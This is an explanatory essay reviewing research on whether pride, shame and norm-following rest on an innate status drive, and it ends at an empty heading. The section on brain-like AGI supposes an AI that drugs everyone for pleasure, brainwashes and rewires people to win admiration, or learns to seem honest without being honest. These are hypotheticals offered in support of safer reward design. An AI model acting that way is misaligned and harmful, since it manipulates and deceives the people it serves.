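# Whether pride, shame and norm-following can exist without an innate status drive

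## What it means for an emotion to rest on a status drive

Pride, shame, guilt and embarrassment are called the self-conscious emotions because people feel them about themselves, as judged by some standard or audience. In human groups, these emotions go together with following norms (shared rules about how to behave), scolding people who break them, and copying people one admires. Psychologists and evolutionary theorists disagree about what drives these emotions and habits. One tradition traces them to an innate concern for rank, so that pride is roughly pleasure at gaining rank and shame is pain at losing it. Another traces them to different wants, such as wanting to be valued, to belong, to be right or to avoid hurting people. The dispute has recently become practical because some AI safety researchers hope to give a future machine something like the human social emotions, preferably without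 a drive for status.

A basketball player scores twenty points in a game her team wins. The crowd applauds as she walks off, and she feels proud. If a teammate had scored thirty, she would have felt less proud, even though she had scored the same twenty points. What is her pride about?

If a player is less proud of her twenty points when a teammate scores thirty, that suggests her pride is about coming first, but other explanations predict the same drop. The teammate's thirty points might show that the opposing defence was weak, which would make her twenty less impressive. The crowd might have given the teammate some of the applause she would have received. Or the team might need her less because it has a better scorer. Under each of these explanations, she feels worse when a teammate outscores her even though she does not care about her position as such. Telling the explanations apart requires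 a separate word for each thing she might care about.

### The terms

Rank is a person's position relative to others in a group, however that person came by it. The player has rank as the top scorer. If her teammates pass her the ball and ask for her advice because they think she is good, she has prestige, which is rank that others grant freely, out of respect or admiration. A teammate who gets the best locker because everyone fears her temper has dominance, which is rank held through force, threat or fear. Status here means the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives, so it is the same as prestige. Some authors use the word to include dominance too.

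A reserve who hardly ever plays and whom nobody looks up to has low rank, but if she broke her leg, half the team would be at the hospital that night. She has high social value, meaning that other people give a lot of weight to her welfare and company. This idea is central to the work of the psychologist Daniel Sznycer, who defines social valuation in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019) as a state that inclines someone to attend to another person, associate with her, or give up some of their own welfare for hers. In practice rank and social value overlap. Sznycer counts the power to hurt people, along with the power to help them, among the things that raise the weight others attach to someone's welfare, so the others may give some weight to the welfare of the teammate with the temper, as well as giving up the locker.

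Approval is another person's positive feeling towards oneself or one's action, like the crowd's pleasure when the ball goes in. It is smaller and briefer than status, and it need not change anyone's rank, since a crowd can cheer both teams.

An innate drive is a reward or punishment signal that the genome builds into the brain. Food, for example, is rewarding to a hungry baby before anyone has taught her anything. A status drive is an innate drive whose reward depends on one's rank, or on gains in rank. Someone can want status without having a status drive if they have learned what status gets them, just as people learn to want money.

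### Four claims in one phrase

To say that shame "rests on" a status drive can mean at least four things. It can be a claim about descent, that shame evolved from a signal of submission, or about function, that natural selection favoured shame because it helped our ancestors manage their rank. It can also be a claim about shared mechanism, that the same brain circuit produces both shame and the appetite for rank, or about motive, that the ashamed person wants her rank back. These claims are easy to confuse because evidence for one tends to sound like evidence for the others.

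There is fair evidence that shame descends from submission. Ashamed people slump, lower their heads and look away. Landers and Sznycer (2022), in *The evolution of shame and its display*, point out how much this resembles the submission displays of animals in contests over dominance, and they list related or parallel displays in species from macaques to stone crabs. Suppose the posture did come from such displays. A manager forgets the funeral of her assistant's father, and when the assistant returns to work she cannot look at him. She lowers her head much as a beaten macaque does, but she outranks him and will go on outranking him. She is troubled because he now thinks she doesn't care about him. An old posture has acquired a new trigger, and neither the circuit behind it nor her own wish need have anything to do with rank. Such reuse is common in bodies. Two of the small bones in the human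 middle ear, for example, descend from jaw bones. Landers and Sznycer themselves combine the submissive ancestry with a function other than managing rank. They propose that shame limits how far other people devalue someone when damaging information about her gets out.

The function of these emotions is disputed. Sznycer's review describes rival proposals for pride: that it exists to raise a person's value in the minds of others, to reward conformity with norms, or to promote dominance. Even if natural selection favoured pride purely because proud people gained rank, it doesn't follow that anyone's brain keeps track of rank. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains that a reward for survival or reproduction itself would arrive far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution produced intermediate rewards.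 Children play tag because they enjoy it, for example, and the skills they build matter only later. Natural selection could likewise have led people to gain rank by making it pleasant to see others delighted by something they had done. The basketball player would then practise to see that delight, and her rank would rise as a by-product, without her brain tracking rank or her wanting it.

Motive is the hardest of the four to infer from behaviour. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of bringing good news to a friend called Zoe. If prestige is always the goal, the messenger looks forward to Zoe admiring him a little more afterwards. Byrnes prefers to think that Zoe's happiness is already the reward, and that the extra admiration is incidental. He calls this a minor dispute, since both views predict more or less the same behaviour. That is probably right for everyday purposes,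 but the predictions can differ in constructed cases. Suppose the messenger leaves town tomorrow and will never again meet Zoe or anyone she knows. He has no prestige to gain, so if prestige was all he wanted, he should be happy to let somebody else tell her.

Pride and status-seeking could share a mechanism in two ways. The brain might have a status drive in the strict sense, a circuit that responds to gains in rank, and pride might be how its reward feels. Or the circuit might respond to something else and give rise to both pride and the desire for rank. Byrnes's theory is of the second kind. It proposes an innate signal, Approval Reward, that makes it rewarding when people we like or admire feel good about us. If the theory is correct, there is no status drive, but pride and status-seeking could be as hard to separate as if there were one.

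### Reward functions and brain-like AGI

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries things out, receives a score, and gradually comes to do more of what scored well. The reward function produces the score. It can be very short, such as one point for winning a chess game and nothing otherwise. The chess program may also come to pursue other goals, such as control of the centre or a safe king, but only because they have tended to lead to wins. Goals that the program picks up this way, without a programmer writing them down, are learned goals.

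We can imagine the same process in the player's childhood. Suppose her brain has a single social reward, a pulse that comes whenever a familiar person is visibly delighted with her. At four she throws a ball into a basket and her father beams. Her brain strengthens whatever led up to the pulse and begins to predict it. After enough repetitions, the sight of a hoop excites her a little, and she starts to practise alone. By sixteen she wants a good jump shot, her coach's respect, and to be top scorer, because top scorers are the people everyone at her school is delighted with. At a school where people rolled their eyes at anyone who kept count of their points, the same pulse would have given her different ambitions.

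Byrnes, as Asterisk describes his account, divides the human brain broadly into two subsystems. The learning subsystem (chiefly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) can do little at birth and learns continuously. The steering subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem) issues the rewards, and evolution has mostly fixed it. Suppose someone makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires and feels ashamed. On this account, her steering subsystem must have issued some kind of punishment, even though it contains no concept of a scientist, respect or status. Byrnes explains this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict, from activity in the learning subsystem, one particular thing the steering subsystem is about to do, for instance whether it will trigger tears or how much reward it will issue. Through these predictions, a learned thought such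 as "she saw me get it wrong" can come to trigger an ancient punishment signal.

If this is how brains work, a status drive in the strict sense looks difficult to build. Rank is abstract and takes different forms in a chess club and a prison, so the genome would need to encode some way of recognising it in advance. But rank also has simpler cues, such as who steps aside for whom, and an innate circuit might respond to those. Many evolutionary psychologists would also reject this premise about how brains work. Sznycer, for example, proposes an innate system specialised for social valuation, with settings that depend on local information. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details".

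Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and is motivated by the same broad principles as the human brain. Today's large language models work differently, and if they prove sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain will have little to offer AI safety, according to the essay. A brain-like AGI's source code would contain what he calls a "reward function slot", which programmers could fill with anything they liked. Good motives have to come from some reward, so leaving the slot empty would not produce a harmless, decent machine. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes observes that MuZero, a reinforcement learning program, would emit random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

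In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes starts from human social instincts and proposes leaving some out, including status-seeking. He wants to keep norm-following because he considers kindness alone dangerous in a very powerful machine. An AGI whose only reward was human pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks that in people, pride in their own honesty, respect for what others want, and norms they have made their own provide a counterweight. A desire for admiration, however, could lead a superintelligent machine to brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more. Vain humans mostly live among others of comparable power who can catch them out and shame them, but a superintelligence might not.

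Two of the four claims don't matter to this designer. She is writing new code, so she isn't bound by the ancestry of shame or by whatever advantage led natural selection to favour it. Motives matter a great deal as an outcome, because the worry is which ones the machine will end up with, but she can't write them directly into a learning system of this kind. She chooses the reward and the training, and the motives develop from those. So she most needs to know whether the reward that produces norm-following also produces status-seeking, which is the question of shared mechanism.

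If one signal drives status-seeking and another supports pride and norm-following, a designer can omit the first and keep the second. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that people have "a drive to feel feared", distinct from any drive to feel liked or admired. A machine could presumably lack that drive and still follow norms. If a single status drive is behind both status-seeking and norm-following, omitting it removes pride and norm-following too. If an approval signal is behind both, there is no separate status drive to remove. Byrnes worries about a version of this last case. An AGI that learns to win one person's approval may learn to seem honest sooner than it learns to be honest, and he expects such a machine to have "more of a conventional status drive", although its programmers never rewarded rank. The designer would then have to work on whose approval counts, or on what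 the machine learns to do to get it.

### What would count as separation

To test whether shame or norm-following rests on a status drive, researchers can look for cases where either occurs without that drive. A person who does not care about her standing but feels deeply ashamed when she lets down a friend would be such a case. So would a child who corrects other children's mistakes in a game at an age when she has no interest in who ranks above whom. A drug might reduce people's competitiveness without changing their conformity. A machine might learn the local rules though nothing in its code rewards rank.

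All of these can mislead. A motive that seems absent may only have taken another form, as when a monk who has given up every worldly honour competes to be the humblest in the monastery. An insensitive test can also make two traits look separate when they are not. Suppose a drug weakens a single circuit that underlies both competitiveness and conformity, but only the test of competitiveness is sensitive enough to detect the change. Competitiveness will then seem to fall while conformity stays the same. Such a result is much harder to explain away if another drug produces the reverse pattern, or another group of people shows it, with the desire for rank intact and the concern for norms gone.

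Adults pose a further problem because they may be acting out of habit. Someone who has lost all interest in rank may still follow norms that she first learned in order to gain it. Children are more informative because researchers can watch them learn. Even in children, though, a difference in motives does not prove a difference in circuits. Two people with the same approval signal could grow up in different company, and only one of them come to want rank. That would still be useful to a designer, who could try to prevent the desire for rank through training if she could not prevent it by leaving out a circuit.

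Anyone can read a machine's reward function and check that it does not include status. If such a machine learned norms, it would prove that an agent can learn them without a reward for status, but would leave open whether people learn them that way.

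## Wanting status and wanting to belong

Most people want both affection and respect. On a team, a reserve who rarely plays may have her teammates' affection, while the top scorer has their respect. Psychologists have proposed a basic motive behind each, a need to belong and a desire for status. If the desire for status is basic, pride and shame may well depend on it. If people seek status only as one way of winning acceptance, there is less reason to suspect a status drive in the brain.

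### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, argued that people have an innate drive to form and keep at least a few lasting relationships. People want frequent, pleasant contact with the same few others, in relationships where each cares about the other's welfare. Chatting to a different stranger on the train every morning doesn't satisfy this need, and marriage to a devoted husband who is always at sea satisfies it only partly. The need doesn't involve rank, so a group of equals could satisfy it for every member.

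The need to belong should ease once it is met, as hunger does. A person with several close friends ought to put less effort into finding another, and someone who loses a friend should in time be able to replace him, at least partly. Baumeister and Leary also explained why natural selection might have favoured such a need. Groups share food and look after orphans, and a lone person is at a severe disadvantage when competing with a group. People who felt distress when alone and pleasure in company would have learned to stay close to others. This is an innate drive in the strict sense, because the pleasure and distress are built in, and people learn from them whom to seek out and how.

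Baumeister and Leary also used the need to belong to explain other motives. They suspected that the desire for power grows out of it, and they linked the desire for approval to it too, since people seldom form bonds with someone they disapprove of. They noted that people prefer achievements that others recognise to solitary ones. On this view, the basketball player wants to be top scorer because she ultimately wants the team to keep her. Leary and Gabriel (2022) restate the central claim in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, and again stress how much thought, time and energy people spend on winning acceptance.

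### The desire for status

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, deny that status is an offshoot of belonging. By status they mean prestige and not dominance, and they hold that people grant it to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. They call a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria:

- Satisfying or frustrating it affects lasting wellbeing and health, as well as passing moods.
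- It drives a wide range of thoughts, feelings and actions.
- It does not derive from some other motive.
- It operates in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

A craving for ice cream fails, for instance, because it derives from hunger.

Extensive evidence links status to wellbeing. Across several studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people with more status were happier. The average standardised coefficient was .45, so a difference of one standard deviation in status went with a difference of almost half a standard deviation in wellbeing. When MBA students moved into their first jobs, those whose status rose became happier, and those whose status fell became less happy. In another study, researchers exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop an infection.

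Much of this relies on what people say about themselves, and a cheerful person may overrate both her life and other people's respect for her. Ratings by peers help, and they agree moderately well with people's own ratings (the correlation is about .5), but mood could still have a large effect on the self-ratings. In one study that Anderson and colleagues cite, of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, respect predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need measured. But the researchers measured respect partly by asking people whether they felt proud of something, so using this result to show that pride depends on status would be circular.

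The review's behavioural examples include a company where the vice presidents all started with one-pen desk sets. One of them moved up to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three pens. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a grander job title. A study of homicides in Detroit found that fatal fights between men typically began with a trivial matter that threatened someone's standing, such as whose turn it was at the pool table. Some of the other behaviour the review lists fits a liking for approval just as well. People give more to a group fund when others can see them give, which Anderson and colleagues read as a pursuit of status, but someone who simply enjoyed the others' pleasure at her generosity would do the same. The pens are harder to explain that way, since an extra pen on one person's desk gives colleagues no pleasure.

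Status also seems to differ from belonging in that people don't reach a point where they have enough. In one experiment, negotiators who were randomly chosen to be told that they were among the most respected people in their industry cared more than the others about whether their opponent showed them respect. Anderson and colleagues suggest that gaining status may strengthen the desire for it. That may be right, but the negotiators may also have started to expect respect, and so minded more when they didn't get it.

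There is less evidence for universality, by the review's own account, because few researchers have compared cultures. The available evidence still supports it. For example, people in the United States report seeking a supervisor's respect by displaying their awards, while people in Latin America report helping colleagues with personal problems outside working hours. Not everyone picks the top position when offered a choice. In one study, 88 per cent of participants preferred first or second place in a laboratory group, but in another only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top of a real group they belonged to. Follow-up studies found that people chose a lower place when they thought the group expected it of them.

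Even if the desire for status is universal, it could be learned. Anderson and colleagues give two reasons to expect a widespread desire for status. One is evolutionary. The other is that status differences seem to arise in every human group, and people with high status get more attention, more influence and better access to scarce goods. A child growing up anywhere could discover this. Almost everyone in a market economy wants money, people suffer when they lack it, and some kill for it, yet nobody thinks the desire for money is innate. That desire would meet three of the four criteria, at least among people who use money. It would not meet the fourth, that the desire does not derive from another motive, because people want money for what it buys. So if these criteria can show anything about whether the desire for status is innate, the argument depends mainly on the claim that it meets the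 fourth.

### Is status a means to belonging?

Anderson and colleagues test that claim against one possible source of the desire for respect, the need to belong. If people wanted respect only to win acceptance, someone whom everybody already accepts should gain nothing more from being respected. But among students in grades 7 to 11, classmates' ratings of a student's status predicted self-esteem and depression even after the researcher adjusted for how much classmates liked spending time with that student. In an experiment, Leary himself and two colleagues gave people false reports of how many group members had nominated them as leader and how many had wanted them in the group. Each kind of report affected self-esteem independently of the other.

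People also do things for status that do little for their popularity. When researchers told participants to get a partner to like them, the participants nodded, smiled and paid compliments. Participants trying to seem competent avoided compliments. MBA students with a stronger desire for respect asked fewer classmates for help, although asking for help can make a person more likeable. In another study, the desire for status predicted how far people overestimated their own abilities, but the need to belong did not.

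The statistical part of this case has a weakness, because respected people tend to be popular too and a questionnaire measures acceptance only roughly. Even if only acceptance raised self-esteem, ratings of respect would partly reflect the acceptance that the questionnaire missed, so respect would appear to have its own effect. Experiments avoid this problem, which makes Leary's false nominations more persuasive than the classroom ratings. But even in the experiments, participants who heard that the group wanted them as leader presumably assumed that it also wanted them as a member.

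A more basic difficulty is that a desire can outlive the reason someone acquired it. A girl learns at six that her parents hug her when she wins. At thirty she may still want to win in front of people whose friendship means nothing to her, and adjusting for how well those people accept her would not show where the desire came from. A learned desire for status could also begin with something other than belonging, such as the pleasure of applause. Applause from a crowd of strangers offers no lasting relationship, so such a desire would pass every test for independence from belonging. The evidence counts against the idea that adults seek respect only as a means to acceptance, but it leaves open whether the genome supplies a separate reward for rank or whether, as Byrnes suspects, rank is too abstract for that.

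### Two gauges of self-esteem

Self-esteem is obviously connected to pride and shame, and psychologists have based one theory of it on the desire for status and another on the desire to belong. Leary and colleagues proposed in 1995 that self-esteem works as a "sociometer", a gauge of how far other people include someone. Thirst is a sign that the body lacks water, and it moves people to drink. In the same way, self-esteem should fall when others exclude a person, and the unpleasant feeling should prompt her to make friends or repair a friendship. Leary later widened the theory so that self-esteem tracks how much others value a relationship with the person in general, but that version is vaguer and harder to test.

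Hierometer theory adds a gauge for status. *The ups and downs of social life* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2020) explains that it should work differently from the sociometer because everyone in a group can fit in, but they can't all stand out, so people have to compete for status and some will lose. Someone who has been losing does better to back down, and someone who has been winning does better to press on. A low sociometer reading should therefore prompt a person to try to regain acceptance, whereas a low hierometer reading should prompt her to put up with low status, at least for now. The theory also covers narcissism, here meaning a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, involving grandiosity and a sense of entitlement. According to *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, people high in this trait prefer admiration to love even from their romantic partners.

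To compare the theories, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, first surveyed 940 adults from more than 60 countries. Participants rated how much others looked up to them and valued their opinions (status), and how much others liked and accepted them (inclusion). Each measure predicted self-esteem when the researchers held the other constant, with partial correlations of .30 for status and .31 for inclusion. Narcissism was associated with status (.31) but had almost no relation to inclusion (.01). A second survey, of 627 Americans, used different questionnaires for self-esteem and narcissism, and the partial correlations with self-esteem were .42 for status and .35 for inclusion. Narcissism again rose with status (.40) but fell with inclusion (−.22).

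The researchers dropped three of their original statements, which were about whether other people approved of how the participant lived, thought well of the participant's conduct and approved of the participant's behaviour. These statements clustered with each other rather than with those about status or inclusion, perhaps only because their wording was so similar. But approval of their conduct is what people get for following norms. The surveys therefore left out the social good that matters most for norm-following, and can't be used to test whether self-esteem tracks it.

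Surveys can't show what causes what, so Mahadevan and colleagues also ran two experiments. Students took a bogus 90-item test that they believed could forecast their social future. The computer randomly told each student that they had scored near the 90th or 35th percentile for potential status, and likewise for potential inclusion. Among 104 students in the first experiment, a forecast of high status raised average self-esteem from 4.54 to 5.35 on a seven-point scale, and a forecast of high inclusion raised it from 4.61 to 5.22. Only the status forecast affected narcissism.

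In the second experiment, 259 students rated how they felt about themselves from 1 (very bad) to 8 (very good). The results include average ratings for students who expected only status or only belonging.

| | High inclusion | Low inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **High status** | 6.87 | 4.94 |
| **Low status** | 4.37 | 3.94 |

The top right cell describes an admired outsider, such as a surgeon whom colleagues consult on every difficult case but never invite to lunch. The bottom left describes a group member who is loved but not looked up to. Students who already expected acceptance gained 2.5 points from respect, while those who expected rejection gained 1 point. If respect were useful only for gaining acceptance, the students who expected acceptance should have gained less. This interaction did not appear in the first experiment, so the exact pattern may not be reliable, but respect and acceptance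 each made a difference in both experiments.

The bottom left cell is surprisingly low. Students who expected affection without respect scored only 0.43 points above those who expected neither, a difference small enough to be chance. This probably doesn't mean that the popular reserve is miserable. Students given the low-status forecast were warned that others might see them as "foolish or inept", whereas the reserve's teammates just don't look up to her. The experiment thus mixed low rank with contempt, and people might hate contempt without caring where they rank. It also presented inclusion as a percentile, so even students who got good news about friendship learned that they would be more popular than their peers. This made the two forecasts comparable, but neither separates having something from having more of it than others.

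The 2020 study tested whether the same links hold within one person's life by having 415 people keep a diary for ten days. They reported higher self-esteem on days when they felt more respected and more included, and higher narcissism only on days when they felt more respected. Mahadevan and colleagues also found that people behaved more warmly towards others on days when their self-esteem was higher. This fits badly with the idea of the sociometer as a corrective device, in which low self-esteem prompts people to seek company. The diaries can't settle the matter, because being friendly may itself have raised self-esteem that day. Self-esteem may still be a decent gauge of inclusion even if low self-esteem doesn't prompt people to seek company.

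Schepke (2023), in *New study identifies two factors that help explain the link between narcissism*, reports research in which people high in narcissistic admiration, the self-promoting side of narcissism, felt higher in status and more included than others did. In the surveys by Mahadevan and colleagues, narcissism also correlated with inclusion, but not when the researchers held status constant. People with high opinions of themselves seem to believe that others both admire and like them, and the belief about admiration distinguishes them.

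### Respect, or more respect than others

A person could want respect without wanting to be above anyone, and might be happiest in a group where everyone respected everyone else. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment with 226 participants, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If they had wanted only respect, sharing it should not have made them feel worse.

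That is evidence that people enjoy the comparison itself, but it has other possible explanations. A group that respects all its members may not be very discerning, so its respect is weak evidence of any one member's merit, much as a top grade means less when the whole class gets one. Deference is also limited in a way that respect is not, since six friends can all think highly of each other but can't all choose the restaurant. And a person whose whole group receives praise comes to expect it, and expected rewards tend to be less exciting. An experimenter could test the first explanation by having strict judges assess each member separately, so that everyone's high status was clearly deserved. If people still felt worse when they shared high status, that would count against the explanation.

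Economists have found the same preference with other goods. Many people would accept a lower salary, or even less beauty, as long as they had more than everyone else. The preference is weak for holiday time and strong for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that people want status. Praise is the most interesting case because it is a form of approval, and people wanted more of it than their colleagues got. But if a supervisor has only one promotion to give, praise for a colleague is bad news even for someone who doesn't care about rank. Praise from someone with no promotions to give, such as a grandmother, would make a better test.

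## Whether pride and shame follow rank or social value

Self-esteem rises with both respect and acceptance, but it is a general opinion of oneself, whereas pride and shame are usually about something in particular. Suppose a head chef serves undercooked chicken, several customers fall ill, and the rest of the kitchen finds out it was her fault. She feels ashamed. One theory attributes her shame to a drop in rank, another to the people around her caring less about her, and a third to her own conclusion that she is a careless person.

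### Three accounts of shame

The psychologist Paul Gilbert and the anthropologist Daniel Fessler trace shame to submission. An animal that makes itself small in front of a stronger rival may avoid a beating, so natural selection could have favoured an unpleasant feeling that prompts this behaviour. According to Landers and Sznycer, Gilbert also found that students and depressed patients who are prone to shame tend to see themselves as low in status and to behave submissively. This fits the idea that shame is a response to low rank, although depressed people view most things about themselves negatively.

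In Fessler's account, shame began as a response to being subordinate, and it served to appease superiors. Later, as people came to depend on cooperation, they also began to feel shame when they broke a norm, which pushed them to conform to the group. *The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) reports that Fessler believes the older response survives beside the newer one. The older response would explain why a trainee who has done nothing wrong stares at the floor whenever a famous chef walks in. The newer one would explain why a manager lowers her head after forgetting the funeral of her assistant's father, since she outranks the assistant but has broken a norm. So Fessler explains the origin of shame by rank, but he doesn't think a loss of rank has to trigger it now. In principle, someone with no interest in rank could still be ashamed of breaking a norm. Whether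 that happens in practice may depend on how far the two responses still share a circuit.

Sznycer and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that shame protects social value by discouraging people from doing things that would make others care less about them, and by prompting them to hide such things or make amends afterwards. Pride, in their view, makes valued acts attractive in advance, then moves people to let others know about them and to expect better treatment. Robertson and colleagues use a study of the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow food in the Ecuadorian Amazon, to illustrate why social value might have mattered so much. Of those studied, 65 per cent had at some point been too ill or injured to feed themselves for a long time, and had survived because family and friends fed them. High rank might help an injured hunter, but he depends more on people who care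 whether he lives. On this account, people can also be ashamed of being ugly or sick, even though neither breaks a norm.

The psychologists June Tangney, Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins have developed attributional theories, in which someone feels shame when an event clashes with who she is or hopes to be and she blames it on her whole, lasting self. If she blames one particular act, she feels guilt instead. A student who fails an exam and concludes that she is stupid is ashamed, whether or not anyone else knows her mark. When Tangney and colleagues analysed people's accounts of real episodes, shame was no more likely than guilt to have occurred in front of others. Tangney has argued that people think about others' opinions because they already feel ashamed, rather than the reverse. If so, a loss of rank or social value can at most give someone a reason to think badly of herself.

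### Matching the emotion to the audience

If shame protects social value, it has to influence people before they act. A chef tempted to skip a temperature check needs some idea of how badly people would take it. She might lose more goodwill than the benefit justified if she felt too little shame, or pass up things that nobody would really mind if she felt too much. So the shame people expect to feel about an act should be roughly in proportion to how much worse others would think of them for it.

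*Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 29 short descriptions, such as having poor table manners, looking after one's children badly, and having no idea how to fire a gun. One group of participants rated how negatively they would view someone of their own age and sex who fitted each description. A separate group rated how much shame they would feel if it applied to them. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each description and correlated the two sets of averages. Because the groups were separate, participants could not make the two sets match by trying to keep their own answers consistent.

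The correlation between shame and the audience's ratings was .69 in the United States, .79 in India and .67 in Israel. It might have arisen only because people dislike being in bad situations, so in a second study other participants in the United States and India rated how sad or anxious they would feel. Shame again matched the audience's ratings closely (.79 and .82). Anxiety matched them less well (.37 and .57), and sadness matched them least (.23 and .36).

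Sznycer's group then used the method in other places and applied it to pride, with descriptions of desirable things such as being trustworthy or having many unique skills. The table gives the average correlations, first with ratings by people in the same country or community, then with ratings by people elsewhere.

| Year | Emotion | Where | Local audience | Audiences elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
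| 2016 | Shame | 3 countries | .72 | .64 |
| 2017 | Pride | 16 countries | .82 | .75 |
| 2018 | Shame | 15 small-scale communities | .84 | .69 |
| 2018 | Pride | 10 small-scale communities | .66 | .29 |

*Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues, 2017) reports the pride study in 16 countries. Its evidence that pride in particular follows the audience's ratings is weaker than the evidence for shame. In India the ratings correlated almost as well with happiness (.76) as with pride (.77), and in the United States the correlations were .72 for happiness and .81 for pride. This may be a fault in the study's descriptions rather than in the theory, because being trustworthy or skilled is pleasant as well as admirable.

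For *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) presented 12 descriptions to 899 people, including nomadic herders in Mongolia, farmers in Nepal and fishers in Mauritius. The lowest of the 15 local correlations was .69. A companion study of pride, *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2018), produced the weaker figures in the last row. *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (Cohen, Chun and Sznycer, 2020) reports successful preregistered replications of the original shame and pride studies.

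Distant places agree partly because of how the researchers wrote the descriptions. They asked about being lazy, for example, rather than about fishing only once a week, because what counts as lazy differs from place to place. When Sznycer's group wrote descriptions that Indians and Americans judged differently, shame and pride stopped matching the foreign audience's judgments. Kamiloğlu, Cong and colleagues (2024) report in *Emotions Across Cultures* that Americans find it more shameful to reveal a personal flaw, such as by getting sick during a team game, while Japanese people find it more shameful to lose face, such as when a stranger catches them talking to themselves. Both the rank and social-value accounts have trouble explaining shame in front of a stranger, who will probably never affect the person's rank or social value.

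These studies establish that people expect to be most ashamed of what others would think worst of. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that this pattern holds even among acts that are about equally disgraceful, so it doesn't depend on mixing trivial faults with terrible ones. Attributional theories could also explain the pattern. People who grow up in the same town learn similar ideas of what a bad person is like. If they apply those ideas to themselves and their neighbours, their shame will match their neighbours' judgements even if they never think about what the neighbours would say.

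The method also cannot separate social value from rank. People who view someone negatively may have stopped caring what happens to her or stopped looking up to her, and the question covers both. In the 2018 study of shame, Sznycer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured negative opinion rather than a drop in social value. Sznycer and colleagues also wrote in 2016 that their data were not well suited to deciding between evolutionary theories of shame.

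One description in the pride study, beating an opponent unconscious in a public fight, comes closer to separating the two accounts. Both could predict some pride in winning, because the 2017 study treats social value broadly enough to include the deference people show to someone dangerous. In several samples, however, the fight was a low outlier, though it should have scored well if pride followed dominance alone. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that the ratings were low because these populations are peaceful. A brawler in such places probably loses prestige as well as goodwill, so the result counts against dominance as the main source of pride but not against prestige.

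### Whether status fits better

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Pride and shame*, asked about status directly. Between 1994 and 2011, 2,751 people in 14 countries had rated how various acts, traits and events would affect a person's status and reputation, from −4 (greatly decrease) to +4 (greatly increase). The full list had 240 items, including being known as a thief and being an exceptional leader. Just over 200 Americans then rated how much pride or shame they would feel about each. The researchers correlated these forecasts with each country's status ratings. The correlations were highest for American ratings and lowest for those from China and Romania.

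| Source of status ratings | Women's pride | Women's shame | Men's pride | Men's shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | .94 | −.88 | .93 | −.84 |
| China | .86 | −.78 | .82 | −.74 |
| Romania | .84 | −.76 | .85 | −.75 |
| Average of 14 countries | .90 | −.83 | .90 | −.80 |

The figures for shame are negative because people expect more shame about things that lower status. Among things that greatly raise status, pride rose more steeply with the size of the gain than shame fell, while shame changed more steeply than pride among things that greatly lower status. Durkee and colleagues take this as tentative evidence for two distinct systems, but they note that the limits of the scale could produce the same pattern, since someone who already expects no pride in being a thief can't report less pride in something that lowers status further.

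These correlations were somewhat larger than those in most of Sznycer's studies, so Durkee and colleagues suggest that pride and shame may be more sensitive to status than to other kinds of social value. If they are right, that would favour a rank account. For shame, however, their average correlations of .80 and .83 are no higher than the .84 that Sznycer's group found in small-scale communities.

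For pride the correlations do differ (.90 against .82), but the difference between the lists of items could explain this. Durkee's list ranged from things that ruin people to things that make them famous, while Sznycer's pride studies used only things that people might view positively. A wider range usually produces a higher correlation. For example, height predicts weight much better in a group that includes toddlers than in a group of adults, although the relation among the adults is the same in both groups.

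The wording is a bigger problem. The people in the 14 countries rated "status and reputation" together, so nobody knows how they would have rated status alone. The Americans who forecast their emotions read only about reputation, and said how much pride or shame they would feel if each item was their reputation within their social group. Someone with a reputation for betraying confidences will lose both influence and friends, and either loss could explain the shame. Unlike Sznycer's questions, the question about emotions also directed people's attention to an audience, which may have raised the correlations further.

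Even with better wording, the two kinds of rating would overlap. Durkee and colleagues describe status as a special case of social value, one that groups give to people who can do a lot for everyone. A skilled hunter is useful to his friends and to the whole camp, so both will think well of him. To find out whether pride and shame follow status or social value more closely, researchers would have to collect separate ratings of each for the same list.

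All the matching studies also rely on participants' forecasts of what they would feel. Durkee and colleagues defend this by arguing that pride and shame are supposed to guide decisions in advance, so a forecast is the right thing to measure. That is reasonable for decisions, but the forecasts may be wrong, and a questionnaire encourages people to reason about what they would feel. A participant asked how ashamed she would be to have bad table manners may just work out how bad most people think bad table manners are.

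### Shame in people who have done nothing wrong

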